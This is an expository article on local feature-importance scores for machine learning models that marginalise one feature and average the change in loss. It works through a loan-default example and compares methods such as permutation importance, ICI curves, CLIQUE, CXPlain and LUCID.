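# Local feature attribution by marginalising a feature out: the average change in loss

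## What it means to remove a feature from a prediction

In machine learning, feature attribution methods score each input of a predictive model by how much it mattered. Many of them remove an input and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*. A local importance score does this for a single prediction. To compute one, an analyst averages over the values the input could have taken, which statisticians call marginalising, and measures the change in the model's error.

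### Models, instances and losses

A model is a function that turns a list of inputs into a prediction. Each input, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, is called a feature. Developers fit the model to past cases, and the function then stays fixed. A single case that the model is applied to is called an instance.

Suppose a lender's model uses two yes/no features, x1 and x2, to predict the probability f(x1, x2) that a borrower will default on a loan. x1 equals 1 if the borrower has missed a payment before, and x2 equals 1 if the borrower has high debt.

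| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | Share of all borrowers | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two features tend to occur together, and four in five borrowers have both or neither. The instance to explain is a borrower with a missed payment and high debt, so the model's prediction is f(1,1) = 0.9. This borrower defaulted, so the true outcome is y = 1.

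A loss measures how far a prediction was from the outcome. Squared loss is (y − f)², which is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for a borrower who defaulted after a prediction of 0.9. If the same borrower had repaid, y would be 0 and the loss 0.81. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the prediction of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of exactly one bit whatever the outcome, and each further halving of the probability assigned to the true outcome adds another bit. If the model had predicted a 0.1 chance of default for a borrower who defaulted, the loss would be 3.32 bits. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when the model assigns the true outcome a probability of zero.

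### One prediction or all of them

A global importance score measures a feature's role across a whole dataset, while a local score measures its role in one prediction. The two can differ greatly. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using an artificial dataset with two relevant features, both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is 1 only when both features exceed −1/3. When the second feature is below that threshold, the outcome is 0 whatever the value of the first. In all other cases, the first feature determines the outcome. A global score combines these two groups of cases into one figure, which doesn't describe the first feature's role in either group.

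Real data show the same thing less starkly. In records of bicycle rentals, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, found that the importance of temperature and of humidity changed substantially over the hours of the day, while the global scores gave each feature a single value. They also point out that quite different local patterns can have the same average, so a global score isn't enough to recover the local ones. The loan model also shows a little of this variation, since a missed payment adds 0.4 to the predicted risk of a borrower with low debt but only 0.3 to that of a borrower with high debt.

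### Effect on the prediction, importance for accuracy

*Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) distinguishes a feature's effect, which is its contribution to the prediction, from its importance, which is its contribution to the model's performance. Measuring importance in this sense requires the true outcome. People often use "important" more loosely, for any feature that changes the prediction.

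In the loan example, if the lender erases the missed payment from the borrower's record, changing x1 from 1 to 0, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This effect of 0.3 is the same whether or not the borrower later defaulted, but the change in loss depends on the outcome. Since the borrower defaulted, the squared loss rises from 0.01 to 0.16, so including the missed payment had improved the prediction. For a borrower with identical features who repaid, the same change would cut the squared loss from 0.81 to 0.36. The missed payment would then have made the prediction worse, and its importance for that instance would be negative.

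Neither measure is better in general. Bladen and colleagues, whose own score uses errors, agree and recommend error-based scores for finding the features that contribute most to a model's local misfit. These scores require a known outcome, though, and a lender deciding on a new application does not have one yet. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, therefore compute the loss against the model's original prediction, which gives what Casalicchio and colleagues would call a measure of effect. Papers use the word "importance" loosely, so readers should check which of the two a score measures.

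### Why an input cannot just be left out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so we cannot learn what a missed payment contributed by leaving it out. The function f, for example, takes two numbers, so f(nothing, 1) is undefined.

Setting a feature to zero, as several methods for images do, still gives the model a specific value for that feature. In the loan data, x1 = 0 means that the borrower has never missed a payment, so f(0,1) = 0.6 is the prediction for someone with high debt and a clean record. The lender wanted the prediction for someone with high debt and an unknown record, who is probably riskier because missed payments and high debt often occur together.

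Covert and colleagues formally define a model with removable features as a function that accepts any subset of the features and meets two conditions. Its output must not depend on the values of the features left out, and it must agree with the original model when every feature is present. Blurring part of a photograph, another common way of "removing" pixels, fails the first condition because a large object such as a mountain remains visible through the blur. Setting a value to zero satisfies both conditions. The conditions are therefore a minimum, and do not determine which of the many functions that meet them gives a sensible answer.

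### Three ways out

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko considered how to remove a feature from a prediction in a 2008 paper on explaining classifiers' predictions for individual instances. They proposed three solutions. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, who later adapted the method to images, describe all three in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017).

The simplest way to remove a feature from a prediction is to mark its value as unknown, but only a few kinds of classifier accept this. With a decision tree, one can follow both branches wherever a split tests the missing feature, then average the results, weighting each branch by how often the data take it. Developers can also blank out values during training so that the model learns to treat a blank as missing information, but someone explaining an existing model usually can't control how it was trained.

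A second solution is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the usual global formula, which is the reduced model's loss minus the full model's loss, averaged over the cases in a test set. The method needs one extra round of training per feature, which Zintgraf and colleagues dismiss as infeasible for deep neural networks and for images, which have thousands of pixels. Retraining also changes the model being explained. A loan model trained without missed payments would put more weight on debt, because debt carries some of the same information. Comparing the two models shows how well a lender could manage without the feature, but a lender who must justify a decision made with the existing model needs to know how far that model's prediction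 depended on the feature.

The third solution keeps the model as it is and marginalises the feature. The analyst holds the other features at the instance's values, runs the model once for each value the removed feature could have taken, and averages the predictions. For the borrower with high debt there are two runs, f(1,1) = 0.9 and f(0,1) = 0.6, and the marginalised prediction lies between them. This works with any model the analyst can query, without retraining or access to its inner workings. The average requires weights, which have to come from a probability distribution.

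### The distributions behind the average

The joint distribution gives the probability of every full combination of feature values. For the loan data, it is the third column of the table, with 0.4 for a borrower who has neither feature, 0.4 for one who has both, and 0.1 for each of the two cases where the borrower has only one.

The marginal distribution of one feature gives the probability of each of its values, whatever the values of the other features. Adding the probabilities in the rows where x1 = 1 gives P(x1 = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so half of all borrowers have missed a payment.

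A feature's conditional distribution is its distribution among cases that share given values of the other features. Half of all borrowers have high debt, and 40% have both high debt and a missed payment. The probability that a borrower with high debt has missed a payment is therefore P(x1 = 1 | x2 = 1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, where the vertical bar means "given that".

An expectation, written E, is an average weighted by probability, and a conditional expectation takes its weights from a conditional distribution. The model's expected output for a borrower about whom the lender knows only that debt is high is

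E[f(X1, X2) | X2 = 1] = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

Capital letters stand for features whose values are not fixed. With marginal weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be 0.75. If the two features were independent, so that debt gave no information about missed payments, the two distributions would be the same, and so would the averages.

For any number of features and any class c, the formula that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko started from is

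p(c | other features) = Σ p(v | other features) × p(c | other features, v),

where the sum runs over all values v of the removed feature. It is an ordinary rule of probability. The last factor is the model's output with v filled in, and the factor before it is the conditional weight.

Marginalising and retraining give the same number if the model is the best possible predictor. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that, for squared loss, the conditional expectation of such a model is also what a model refitted on the remaining features would estimate. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with both features actually default, and 60% of those with high debt alone. Then 84% of all borrowers with high debt default, and a new model trained on debt alone would also arrive at 0.84, given enough data. Models in use are never quite optimal, and the further they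 are from optimal, the more the two numbers differ.

### From shuffled columns to conditional samplers

The scores derive from a global one in Breiman's 2001 paper *Random Forests*, which introduced a model made of many decision trees that vote, and a way to see which variables the votes depended on. Each tree grows from a random sample of the data, so some cases are left over. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among each tree's leftover cases, ran those cases down the tree again, and recorded how much the misclassification rate of the combined vote rose. Shuffling gives each case a value that belonged to some other case, which amounts to a draw from the variable's marginal distribution. In data on how 435 members of the US Congress had voted on 16 issues, shuffling a single issue tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. In diabetes data, adding the variable that ranked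 second by shuffling to a forest built on the top variable alone reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. Breiman's explanation was that the two variables carried some of the same information.

The 2008 method applied the idea to single instances and compared predictions rather than errors, which Breiman had compared. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, illustrates it with a class that depends on whether the number of "yes" values among three yes/no attributes is odd or even, plus a fourth, irrelevant attribute. A perfect model gives the right class a probability of 1. Hiding any one of the three attributes lowers that probability to 0.5, so each scores 0.5, while the fourth scores 0.

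In 2018, Casalicchio and colleagues returned to measuring the loss. Their local importance is the expected change in performance for one observation when a feature is marginalised out, and averaging it over all observations gives a global score like Breiman's. They knew of nothing similar outside random forests. Covert and colleagues classify methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the result. In that scheme, the local score is close to several better-known ones. Measuring the prediction instead of the loss gives the 2008 method. The local score removes a feature once, from the full set. Averaging the feature's contribution over all the subsets it could join instead gives Shapley values.

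The main change in the 2020s was to the weights. The 2008 formula already called for the conditional distribution, but estimating it for many features was impractical, so the method assumed independence and used the marginal distribution. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues took a first step away from this assumption by predicting image patches from the surrounding pixels. Wang and colleagues now fit a separate statistical model, a conditional sampler, that draws plausible values of a feature given everything else about the instance. Bladen and colleagues use the word "conditional" differently, for importance that varies with the values of other features, and they take replacement values from the same fixed grid for every instance.

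## The basic procedure: replace the feature and average the change in loss

The easiest source of substitute values for a feature is its own column in the data. To remove a borrower's payment record, the lender replaces it with other borrowers' payment records one at a time, runs the model on each altered version, and averages the changes in loss. This is called marginal replacement because the substitutes come from the feature's marginal distribution.

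### The steps

The analyst needs a fitted model, a loss, and n instances with known outcomes. The score of one feature for instance i then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on instance i as it stands and compute the loss.
2. Overwrite instance i's value of the feature with the value from instance k. Leave its other features and its outcome alone.
3. Run the model again and compute the new loss.
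4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every k from 1 to n, and average the n differences.

The instances should be held out, meaning that the developers did not use them to fit the model. A model that has partly memorised its training instances has a very low loss on them, so almost any replacement will seem to make its predictions worse. Casalicchio and colleagues allow either training or test data but use test data in their own experiments.

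Their definition, in slightly simplified notation, starts from the change in loss for a single substitute value v:

ΔLᵢ(v) = L(f(v, cᵢ), yᵢ) − L(f(sᵢ, cᵢ), yᵢ).

Here sᵢ is instance i's own value of the feature, cᵢ stands for the values of all its other features, and yᵢ is its outcome. The local importance score is the average over the values that occur in the data:

scoreᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ΔLᵢ(sₖ).

This is an average of the losses. Averaging the predictions first and then computing one loss generally gives a different number.

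For the borrower with a missed payment and high debt who defaulted, the model predicted 0.9, and the log loss was 0.152 bits. Half of all borrowers have missed a payment, so half of the substitutes leave x1 at 1 and change nothing. The other half set x1 to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.737 bits. The score is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.737 − 0.152) = 0.292 bits.

Substitutes that change nothing belong in the average, because a borrower with an unknown record may well have missed a payment. Some versions skip only the case k = i, where the substitute value comes from the instance itself. This removes a small bias, and with 100 borrowers it would raise the score from 0.292 to 0.295.

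### From one borrower to all of them

Suppose the lender has a test set of 100 borrowers in the proportions given earlier, and the model's probabilities are exactly right, so that, for example, 10% of the borrowers with neither feature default. Each borrower's score for the missed-payment feature is then half the change in loss from switching x1.

| Missed payment | High debt | Outcome | Borrowers | Original loss (bits) | Loss with x1 switched (bits) | Score (bits) |
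|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | repaid | 36 | 0.152 | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| 0 | 0 | defaulted | 4 | 3.322 | 1.000 | −1.161 |
| 1 | 0 | repaid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.152 | −0.424 |
| 1 | 0 | defaulted | 5 | 1.000 | 3.322 | 1.161 |
| 0 | 1 | repaid | 4 | 1.322 | 3.322 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | defaulted | 6 | 0.737 | 0.152 | −0.292 |
| 1 | 1 | repaid | 4 | 3.322 | 1.322 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | defaulted | 36 | 0.152 | 0.737 | 0.292 |

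A negative local score is not a sign that the model is faulty. The scores are negative for 19 of the 100 borrowers, even though the model gives every borrower the correct probability. The payment records of these 19 suggested the wrong outcome. Four of them, for example, defaulted despite a clean record and low debt.

The average over all 100 borrowers is 0.231 bits, which is the feature's global permutation importance. The loss changes form a square grid with one row for each instance and one column for each substitute value. An instance's local score is the average of its row, and the global score is the average of the whole grid, which equals the average of the local scores. Each of Breiman's shuffles samples one entry from every row, and averaging over all possible shuffles gives the global score exactly. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) offers a current R package for analysts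 who need only global scores.

### Curves for one instance and for all

A row average doesn't show which substitute values raised the loss. Casalicchio and colleagues therefore plot the whole row as an individual conditional importance (ICI) curve, with the substitute values on the horizontal axis and the change in loss on the vertical axis. The curve passes through zero at the instance's own value. For the borrower above it has only two points, 0 at x1 = 1 and 0.585 at x1 = 0, but for a feature such as age it would have a point for every age in the data. Averaging the column for each substitute value gives the partial importance (PI) curve, which shows how much the loss rises on average when that value replaces the original in everyone's record.

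In one of the 2018 paper's simulations, the outcome depends strongly on X1 when a binary feature X3 is 0, and strongly on X2 when X3 is 1. Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,000 cases and scored it on 100 test sets of 100 cases each. The global scores of X1 and X2 were almost equal, at about 77 in units of squared error. Among cases with X3 = 0, the average local score was 152 for X1 and 1.4 for X2, and among cases with X3 = 1 the two were reversed. Computing these group averages required no further runs of the model, because the local scores had already been calculated.

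PI curves are easier to misread. The same paper includes a random forest that predicts house prices in areas of Boston, where the most important feature was the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". Its PI curve was high below 10%, which Casalicchio and colleagues took as a sign that the feature matters more there. But when they kept only the areas below 10% and recomputed, its global score fell from 32.0 to 10.4. The height of the curve at 5% is the damage from writing 5% into other areas' records. To learn how much the feature matters in areas that really are at 5%, an analyst has to average those areas' local scores. (Part of the fall has another cause, since the substitutes in the second calculation also came only from areas below 10%.)

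A high local score may also mean only that the instance has an unusual feature value, far from most substitutes. In *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance*, a student chapter that Casalicchio supervised at LMU Munich, Wagner simulated an outcome equal to 5x1 + 5x2 + x3 plus noise. A unit of x2 has the same effect everywhere, but the importance curves for x2 rose steeply at both ends. For a model that has learned the rule perfectly, changing x2 from a to v shifts the prediction by 5(v − a) and raises the expected squared loss by 25(v − a)². Since x2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average over all substitutes is 25(a² + 1). An instance with x2 = 0 therefore scores 25 and one with x2 = 2 scores 125, though x2 has the same effect per unit in both. Wagner expects the problem to be milder with absolute error, which penalises large misses less.

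A feature's local scores can vary only because some of its values are unusual. Wagner distinguishes this from real differences in the model's behaviour by fitting a single-split decision tree that predicts the local scores from the other features. If unusual values are the only cause, the other features shouldn't predict the scores, at least when the features are independent. In a simulation where the weight of x2 doubled if x2 was above 2 and x3 was 0, the tree split on x3.

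### The cost, and a shortcut

Filling the whole grid takes n² model runs per feature. The Boston test set had 166 areas, so each feature needed 27,556 runs, and all 13 features needed about 358,000. With 10,000 instances, a single feature would need 100 million. Explaining one instance takes only n runs per feature, or fewer if the feature has few distinct values, as in the loan example, which needs two.

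The usual shortcut is Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the full average with the average of a random sample. The analyst shuffles the feature's column m times, which gives every instance m random substitutes and takes n × m model runs. The 2018 paper's R package, *featureImportance*, shuffles 50 times by default but can compute the full grid instead. It can also put the same chosen values into every instance, which makes the curves easier to compare.

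Sampling adds random error. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) measures this error for the global score, and the same arithmetic works for a single instance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the sampled loss changes divided by the square root of the number of draws, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample average covers the exact value about 95% of the time. For the borrower, each draw gives either 0 or 0.585 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.292. The 95% interval is about ±0.11 bits after 25 draws and ±0.01 after 2,500. More draws can't reduce the uncertainty from a limited dataset, for which Merrick gives a separate interval.

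### The same substitutes for everyone

Because each instance gets its own random draws, two borrowers with identical records can receive different scores. Bladen and colleagues' 2026 method, CLIQUE (Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations), avoids this by using the same M substitutes for every instance. It sorts the feature's training values and picks M values at equal steps through the sorted list, from the minimum to the maximum. The score is again the average new loss minus the original loss, usually with absolute error as the loss and M = 25.

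CLIQUE also uses cross-validation. The software splits the data into five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and scores each instance with the model that did not train on it. This allows all the data to serve as held-out data, but the scores are for five new models rather than the one a lender may already be using. The R package that Bladen and colleagues released in September 2026 has a separate function for scoring an existing model, and they recommend using independent test data with it.

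To test the fixed grid, they compared CLIQUE with a version that differs only in using M random permutations. One test used the artificial AND gate data described earlier, where the outcome is 1 only when both features exceed −1/3. Wherever the feature mattered, the permuted scores varied far more than the grid scores at every M. The grid scores were somewhat off-centre at small M and settled once M reached about 15 or 20.

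A calculation for a model that has learned the AND rule exactly suggests the size of the gain. When both features exceed the threshold, a third of the substitutes for the first feature flip the prediction from 1 to 0, so the exact score is 1/3. With 25 random draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.09. With a grid of 25, every such instance gets the same score, either 8/25 or 9/25. These instances all share the grid's error, so close agreement between their scores doesn't mean they are accurate. A small grid also gives too much weight to extremes. With M = 5, two of the five substitutes are the lowest and highest values in the data.

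The scores can show when a feature matters more. In 1,030 concrete samples, Bladen and colleagues found that cement's average importance for predicting strength was 1.68 times as high in samples up to 75 days old as in older ones.

### Zero scores for unused features

The first feature of the AND gate should score zero wherever the second is below −1/3, because it has no effect there. Bladen and colleagues prove that CLIQUE has this property. If the model's prediction for an instance does not depend on a feature, every substitute value gives the same prediction and loss, so each difference in loss is zero and so is the average.

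The proof applies to the model, not to the world. A random forest trained on 400 cases learns the AND rule only approximately, so its scores are close to zero but not exactly zero. A score of zero also does not show that the model ignored the feature. Suppose a house sells for $300,000, and substituting another value for the feature changes the prediction from $310,000 to $290,000. The absolute error is $10,000 both times, so the loss does not change.

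In 50 repetitions of the AND-gate simulation, Bladen and colleagues measured how far the first feature's scores were from zero in the region where it has no effect. On a scale where each method's largest score is 1, the average distance was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.418 for ICI, and 0.232 and 0.411 for the popular explanation methods SHAP and LIME, respectively. They caution that this tests one property and does not rank the methods overall. However, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) also argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME and local Shapley values can't reliably detect locally important features.

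The result for ICI is puzzling because the proof does not depend on how the analyst picks the substitutes, so it applies equally to the 2018 score. Bladen and colleagues attribute the difference to ICI's design, mistakenly stating that ICI permutes all the features except the one of interest. In the 2018 formula, the feature of interest takes the substitute values while the others stay at cᵢ. The package's source code, *Feature Importance*, does the same by shuffling only the chosen feature.

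The high ICI figure may come from how the package's output was averaged. The code labels each loss change with the instance that supplied the substitute value. Averaging by that instance, instead of by the one that received the value, produces points on the PI curve. For an exact AND-gate model and absolute error, the PI curve of the first feature is 4/9 below the threshold and 2/9 above it, so it is never zero and does not depend on the second feature. This would fit the published plots, where the first feature's ICI scores look the same whether or not the second feature is below the threshold.

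Whatever its cause, the 0.418 is not evidence against the 2018 definition. The fair comparison is between the grid and random permutations, because the permuted version of CLIQUE is the 2018 score with cross-validated models. That comparison supports a narrower claim, that CLIQUE's scores are less noisy with the grid than with random permutations for the same number of substitutes.

### Training a second model to predict the scores

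All these scores require the true outcome and many runs of the model. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) was an early attempt to avoid both requirements at explanation time by training a second model to predict the loss changes.

For each training case with a known outcome, they removed one feature at a time and recorded the rise in the loss. They replaced each removed feature with a single value, either zero or its mean in the data, and mentioned averaging over the feature's distribution as a possibly more principled alternative. With N cases and p features, this takes N(p + 1) model runs, one per case for the original prediction and one for each removal. They then divided each rise by the sum over all the features, so that the scores for a case add up to 1, and trained a neural network to predict these scores from the features. For a new case, one pass through the network gives all the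 scores without needing the outcome.

Dividing each change by the sum of the changes discards information. For the borrower who defaulted, setting x1 to zero raises the loss by 0.585 bits and setting x2 to zero raises it by 0.848, so the shares are 41% and 59%. For an identical borrower who repaid, the changes are −2.000 and −2.322 bits, because both features made the prediction worse. The minus signs cancel in the division, giving shares of 46% and 54%, as if both features had improved the prediction. When some changes are positive and others negative, the shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, though Schwab and Karlen's training method treats them as proportions.

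Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers, one that told handwritten 8s from 3s and another that told gorillas from zebras. For 100 images in each test, they masked the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. CXPlain roughly matched the best competing method on the digits and beat it on the animals, and it produced explanations much faster than LIME or SHAP. The test probably favours CXPlain, though, since its network learned from the effects of masking parts of images.

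A network that predicts scores can also be wrong, so Schwab and Karlen estimated its uncertainty by training several networks on random resamples of the training cases and measuring the spread of their answers. On unseen digits, the spread across as few as five networks correlated with the actual errors in ranking the pixels. Schwab and Karlen note that the second network is unnecessary when the outcomes are available, as they usually are while developers are still testing a model, because the loss changes themselves can serve as the explanation.

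## Choosing the loss, the reference and the order of averaging

The score of 0.292 bits for the missed payment depends on three choices that the phrase "change in loss" doesn't specify. The lender computed a loss for each substitute value and then averaged the losses, compared the predictions with what the borrower actually did, and used log loss. Changing any of these choices changes the score for the same borrower and model, and sometimes its sign.

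### Averaging the losses or the predictions

The 0.292 bits comes from averaging the losses. The lender could instead average the borrower's two equally likely predictions, 0.9 and 0.6, to get a marginalised prediction of 0.75, and then compute the loss of that average, −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits. Subtracting the original loss of 0.152 bits leaves 0.263 bits.

Under squared loss, the difference between the two has a simple formula. Let P be the prediction after a random substitution and μ the average of P. Writing y − P as (y − μ) + (μ − P), squaring and averaging gives

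E[(y − P)²] = (y − μ)² + 2(y − μ) × E[μ − P] + E[(μ − P)²].

The middle term is zero, because the deviations of P from its own average cancel. The last term is the variance of P. Therefore

average of the losses = loss of the average + variance of the substituted predictions.

For the borrower who defaulted, the two scores under squared loss are 0.075 and 0.0525. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of two equally likely predictions of 0.9 and 0.6.

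The gap for log loss has no equally simple formula, but it is never negative. The curve −log₂ p is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is therefore at least the loss at the average probability, and the two are equal only if every substitute gives the actual outcome the same probability. Unlike the variance, this gap depends on the outcome. It is 0.029 bits for the borrower who defaulted. If the same borrower had repaid, the model's probabilities for the actual outcome would have been 0.1 and 0.4, where the curve bends more sharply, and the gap would have been 0.322 bits.

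The gap can be infinite. A random forest can assign the outcome a probability of exactly zero, and if even one substitute causes this, the average of the losses is infinite. The loss of the average stays finite as long as some other substitute leaves the outcome possible. Software often replaces the zero with a tiny number, which hides the problem. If that number is 10⁻¹⁵, one such substitute in a hundred adds about half a bit to the score, more than the whole score of the borrower above.

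The two orders can also disagree about whether a feature helped. Suppose a house sells for $300,000 after a prediction of $310,000, and two equally likely substitutes for its floor area give predictions of $280,000 and $320,000. With prices in thousands of dollars, the original squared loss is 100 and both new losses are 400. Averaging the losses gives 400, so the score is 400 − 100 = +300. Averaging the predictions first gives $300,000, which has a loss of 0, so the score is 0 − 100 = −100.

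Both calculations are correct, but they describe different ways of predicting without the floor area. The average of the losses is what someone would incur on average by filling in a random guess and trusting the resulting prediction. Someone who instead averaged the predictions over all the plausible values would incur the loss of the average. Guessing adds loss from the randomness of the guess to the loss from the missing information, so an analyst who wants to know how much information a feature supplied should average the predictions first. The average of the losses suits a different question, such as how badly the model would do if a clerk typed in the wrong borrower's record.

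Casalicchio and colleagues average the losses, as do Bladen and colleagues. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues write CXPlain's score in general form as the loss of a prediction from which the feature has already been removed, so it is a loss of the average. In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) object to averaging log probabilities because the result no longer corresponds to the probability the model would give with the feature missing.

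The order also affects how many draws an analyst needs. With a single random substitute, both orders give the same result, so a program that draws once per instance estimates the average of the losses, whatever the score is called. With m draws, the expected squared loss of the averaged prediction is (y − μ)² plus the variance divided by m. For the borrower, this loss is too high on average by 0.0225 with one draw and by about 0.002 with ten. The average of the losses is unbiased, though still noisy with few draws.

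### The true outcome or the model's own prediction

So far the reference has been the true outcome, also called the label. With this reference, a score can be negative, as it was for 19 of the 100 borrowers in the test set. If this borrower had repaid, the average of the losses would have been −1 bit, because the payment record would have made the prediction worse.

With a prediction reference, the analyst measures how far each substituted prediction is from the original one and ignores the outcome. Under squared loss, the score is E[(P − p)²], where p is the original prediction and P is the substituted one. The original loss is zero, so there is nothing to subtract, and the score is never negative because it is an average of squares. The borrower's score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.045, which a lender can compute on the day of the application.

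Under squared loss, the prediction-reference score is the average label-reference score over many identical cases, assuming the original prediction was right. In the borrower example, the label-reference score is 0.075 if the borrower defaults and −0.225 if the borrower repays. Weighting these by the model's probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.045, which is the prediction-reference score. The two match because, if the outcome y averages p, the expected value of (y − P)² − (y − p)² is (P − p)².

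That assumption is also a weakness when a model has learned to put too much weight on a feature, because the feature will have a high prediction-reference score on the instances where it causes errors. An analyst who knows the outcomes and wants to find such features needs the label reference.

Log loss needs a small change before it can compare two predictions, because it is not zero when they agree. The usual replacement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(a‖b) is the expected extra loss, in bits, from predicting b when the outcome follows a. It depends on the order of the predictions. Between 0.9 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.326 bits with 0.9 first and 0.449 bits with 0.6 first. Substitutes that change nothing carry half the weight, so the borrower's score is half the divergence, either 0.163 or 0.225 bits. The score of 0.163 matches the label-reference scores, since 0.9 × 0.292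 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.163. Wang and colleagues put the substituted prediction first, which gives 0.225.

Squared loss and the KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each member starts from a strictly convex function φ and is defined as

D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b) × (a − b).

The divergence is the height of the curve φ at a above its tangent at b. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and if the curve is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when a equals b. Setting φ(a) = a² gives (a − b)², and setting φ to the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined below, gives the KL divergence.

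### Dispersion and displacement

LUCID, the method that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, is an average of the losses with a prediction reference and conditional replacement. The name stands for Local Understanding of Covariate Importance with Conditional Density Estimation. For a model g and an instance with feature value z and other features x, its definition is

LUCID = E[ℓ(g(Z′, x), g(z, x))],

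where ℓ is the loss and Z′ is a random draw from the feature's conditional distribution given x.

Under squared loss, the earlier identity splits the score into two parts. That identity holds for any fixed number y, so the original prediction g(z, x) can take its place:

LUCID = variance of g(Z′, x) + (g(z, x) − average of g(Z′, x))².

Wang and colleagues call the variance the dispersion, which measures how much the prediction varies over plausible values of the feature. They call the squared difference the displacement, which measures how far the actual prediction is from the average prediction over those values.

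Among borrowers with high debt, 80% have missed a payment, so the conditional weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the average prediction is 0.84. The scores for the missed-payment feature are as follows.

| Missed payment | Prediction | Dispersion | Displacement | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80%) | 0.9 | 0.0144 | 0.0036 | 0.0180 |
| No (20%) | 0.6 | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.0720 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0288 |

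The clean record has four times the score of the missed payment, because a clean record is more surprising for someone with high debt. All of that difference comes from displacement, because dispersion depends only on the other features and is therefore the same for every borrower with high debt.

Displacement is also a local version of the leave-one-covariate-out score. Suppose an analyst has to predict the model's output without seeing the feature. The constant a that minimises E[(g(Z′, x) − a)²] is the average of g(Z′, x), so the best reduced model predicts 0.84 for every borrower with high debt. The squared difference between the full and reduced models' predictions is then the displacement. This reduced model is fitted to the original model's output, whereas a refitted one is trained on the outcomes and has its own estimation error, so the two can differ in practice.

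On average, LUCID is exactly twice the local leave-one-out score. In the table, the two components both average 0.0144. These averages are always equal because the conditional variance is defined as the average squared distance of a prediction from its conditional mean. But the ratio does not hold for individual borrowers. LUCID is 5 times the leave-one-out score for those with a missed payment and 1.25 times for those without.

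Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, study the corresponding global score with a label reference. Their benchmark is the Total Sobol Index, the rise in expected loss when the best model using all the features is replaced by the best model without one of them. Refitting estimates this index directly. Under squared loss with an optimal model, drawing the feature from its conditional distribution and averaging the losses gives twice the index, for the reason just described, while averaging the predictions before computing the loss gives the index itself. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a corrected score, Sobol-CPI, that estimates the index without refitting the model to the outcomes. The constant factor of two doesn't change how features rank by global score, but it matters when comparing the size of a permutation score with that of a refitting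 score.

For local scores, even the rankings can change. Wang and colleagues show this with an artificial model whose prediction is x1, plus 20 if x2 is among the most extreme 2% of its values. For the other 98% of instances, replacing x2 has a 2% chance of raising the prediction by 20, so the average prediction is 0.4 higher than the original. The displacement for x2 is 0.4² = 0.16, and the dispersion is 7.84. For x1, the displacement is x1² and the dispersion is only 1 or 2, depending on the sign of x2. The leave-one-out score therefore ranks x1 first whenever x1 is more than 0.4 from zero, but LUCID does so only when x1 is more than about 2.5 from zero. The estimated scores ranked the two features differently on 69.6% of the instances tested. Better estimates of the leave-one-out score would not remove the disagreement, because the exact scores also rank the features differently with a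 probability of 67.4%.

Whether the extra term belongs in the score depends on what the user wants to know, though Wang and colleagues present it as fuller information. A rare event that didn't happen is of little use to someone asking why a prediction came out as it did, but it should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to double-check x2 before relying on the prediction. Both terms come from the same model runs, so software can report them separately without running the model again.

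Dispersion makes a score of zero easier to interpret. LUCID is zero only if every plausible value of the feature gives the same prediction as the actual value. This happens when the model doesn't use the feature for that instance, when the other features fully determine its value, or when all its plausible values lead to the same output. Displacement alone can also be zero because higher and lower predictions cancel. If a house has a prediction of $300,000 and two equally likely substitute values give $280,000 and $320,000, the displacement is zero even though the model uses the feature.

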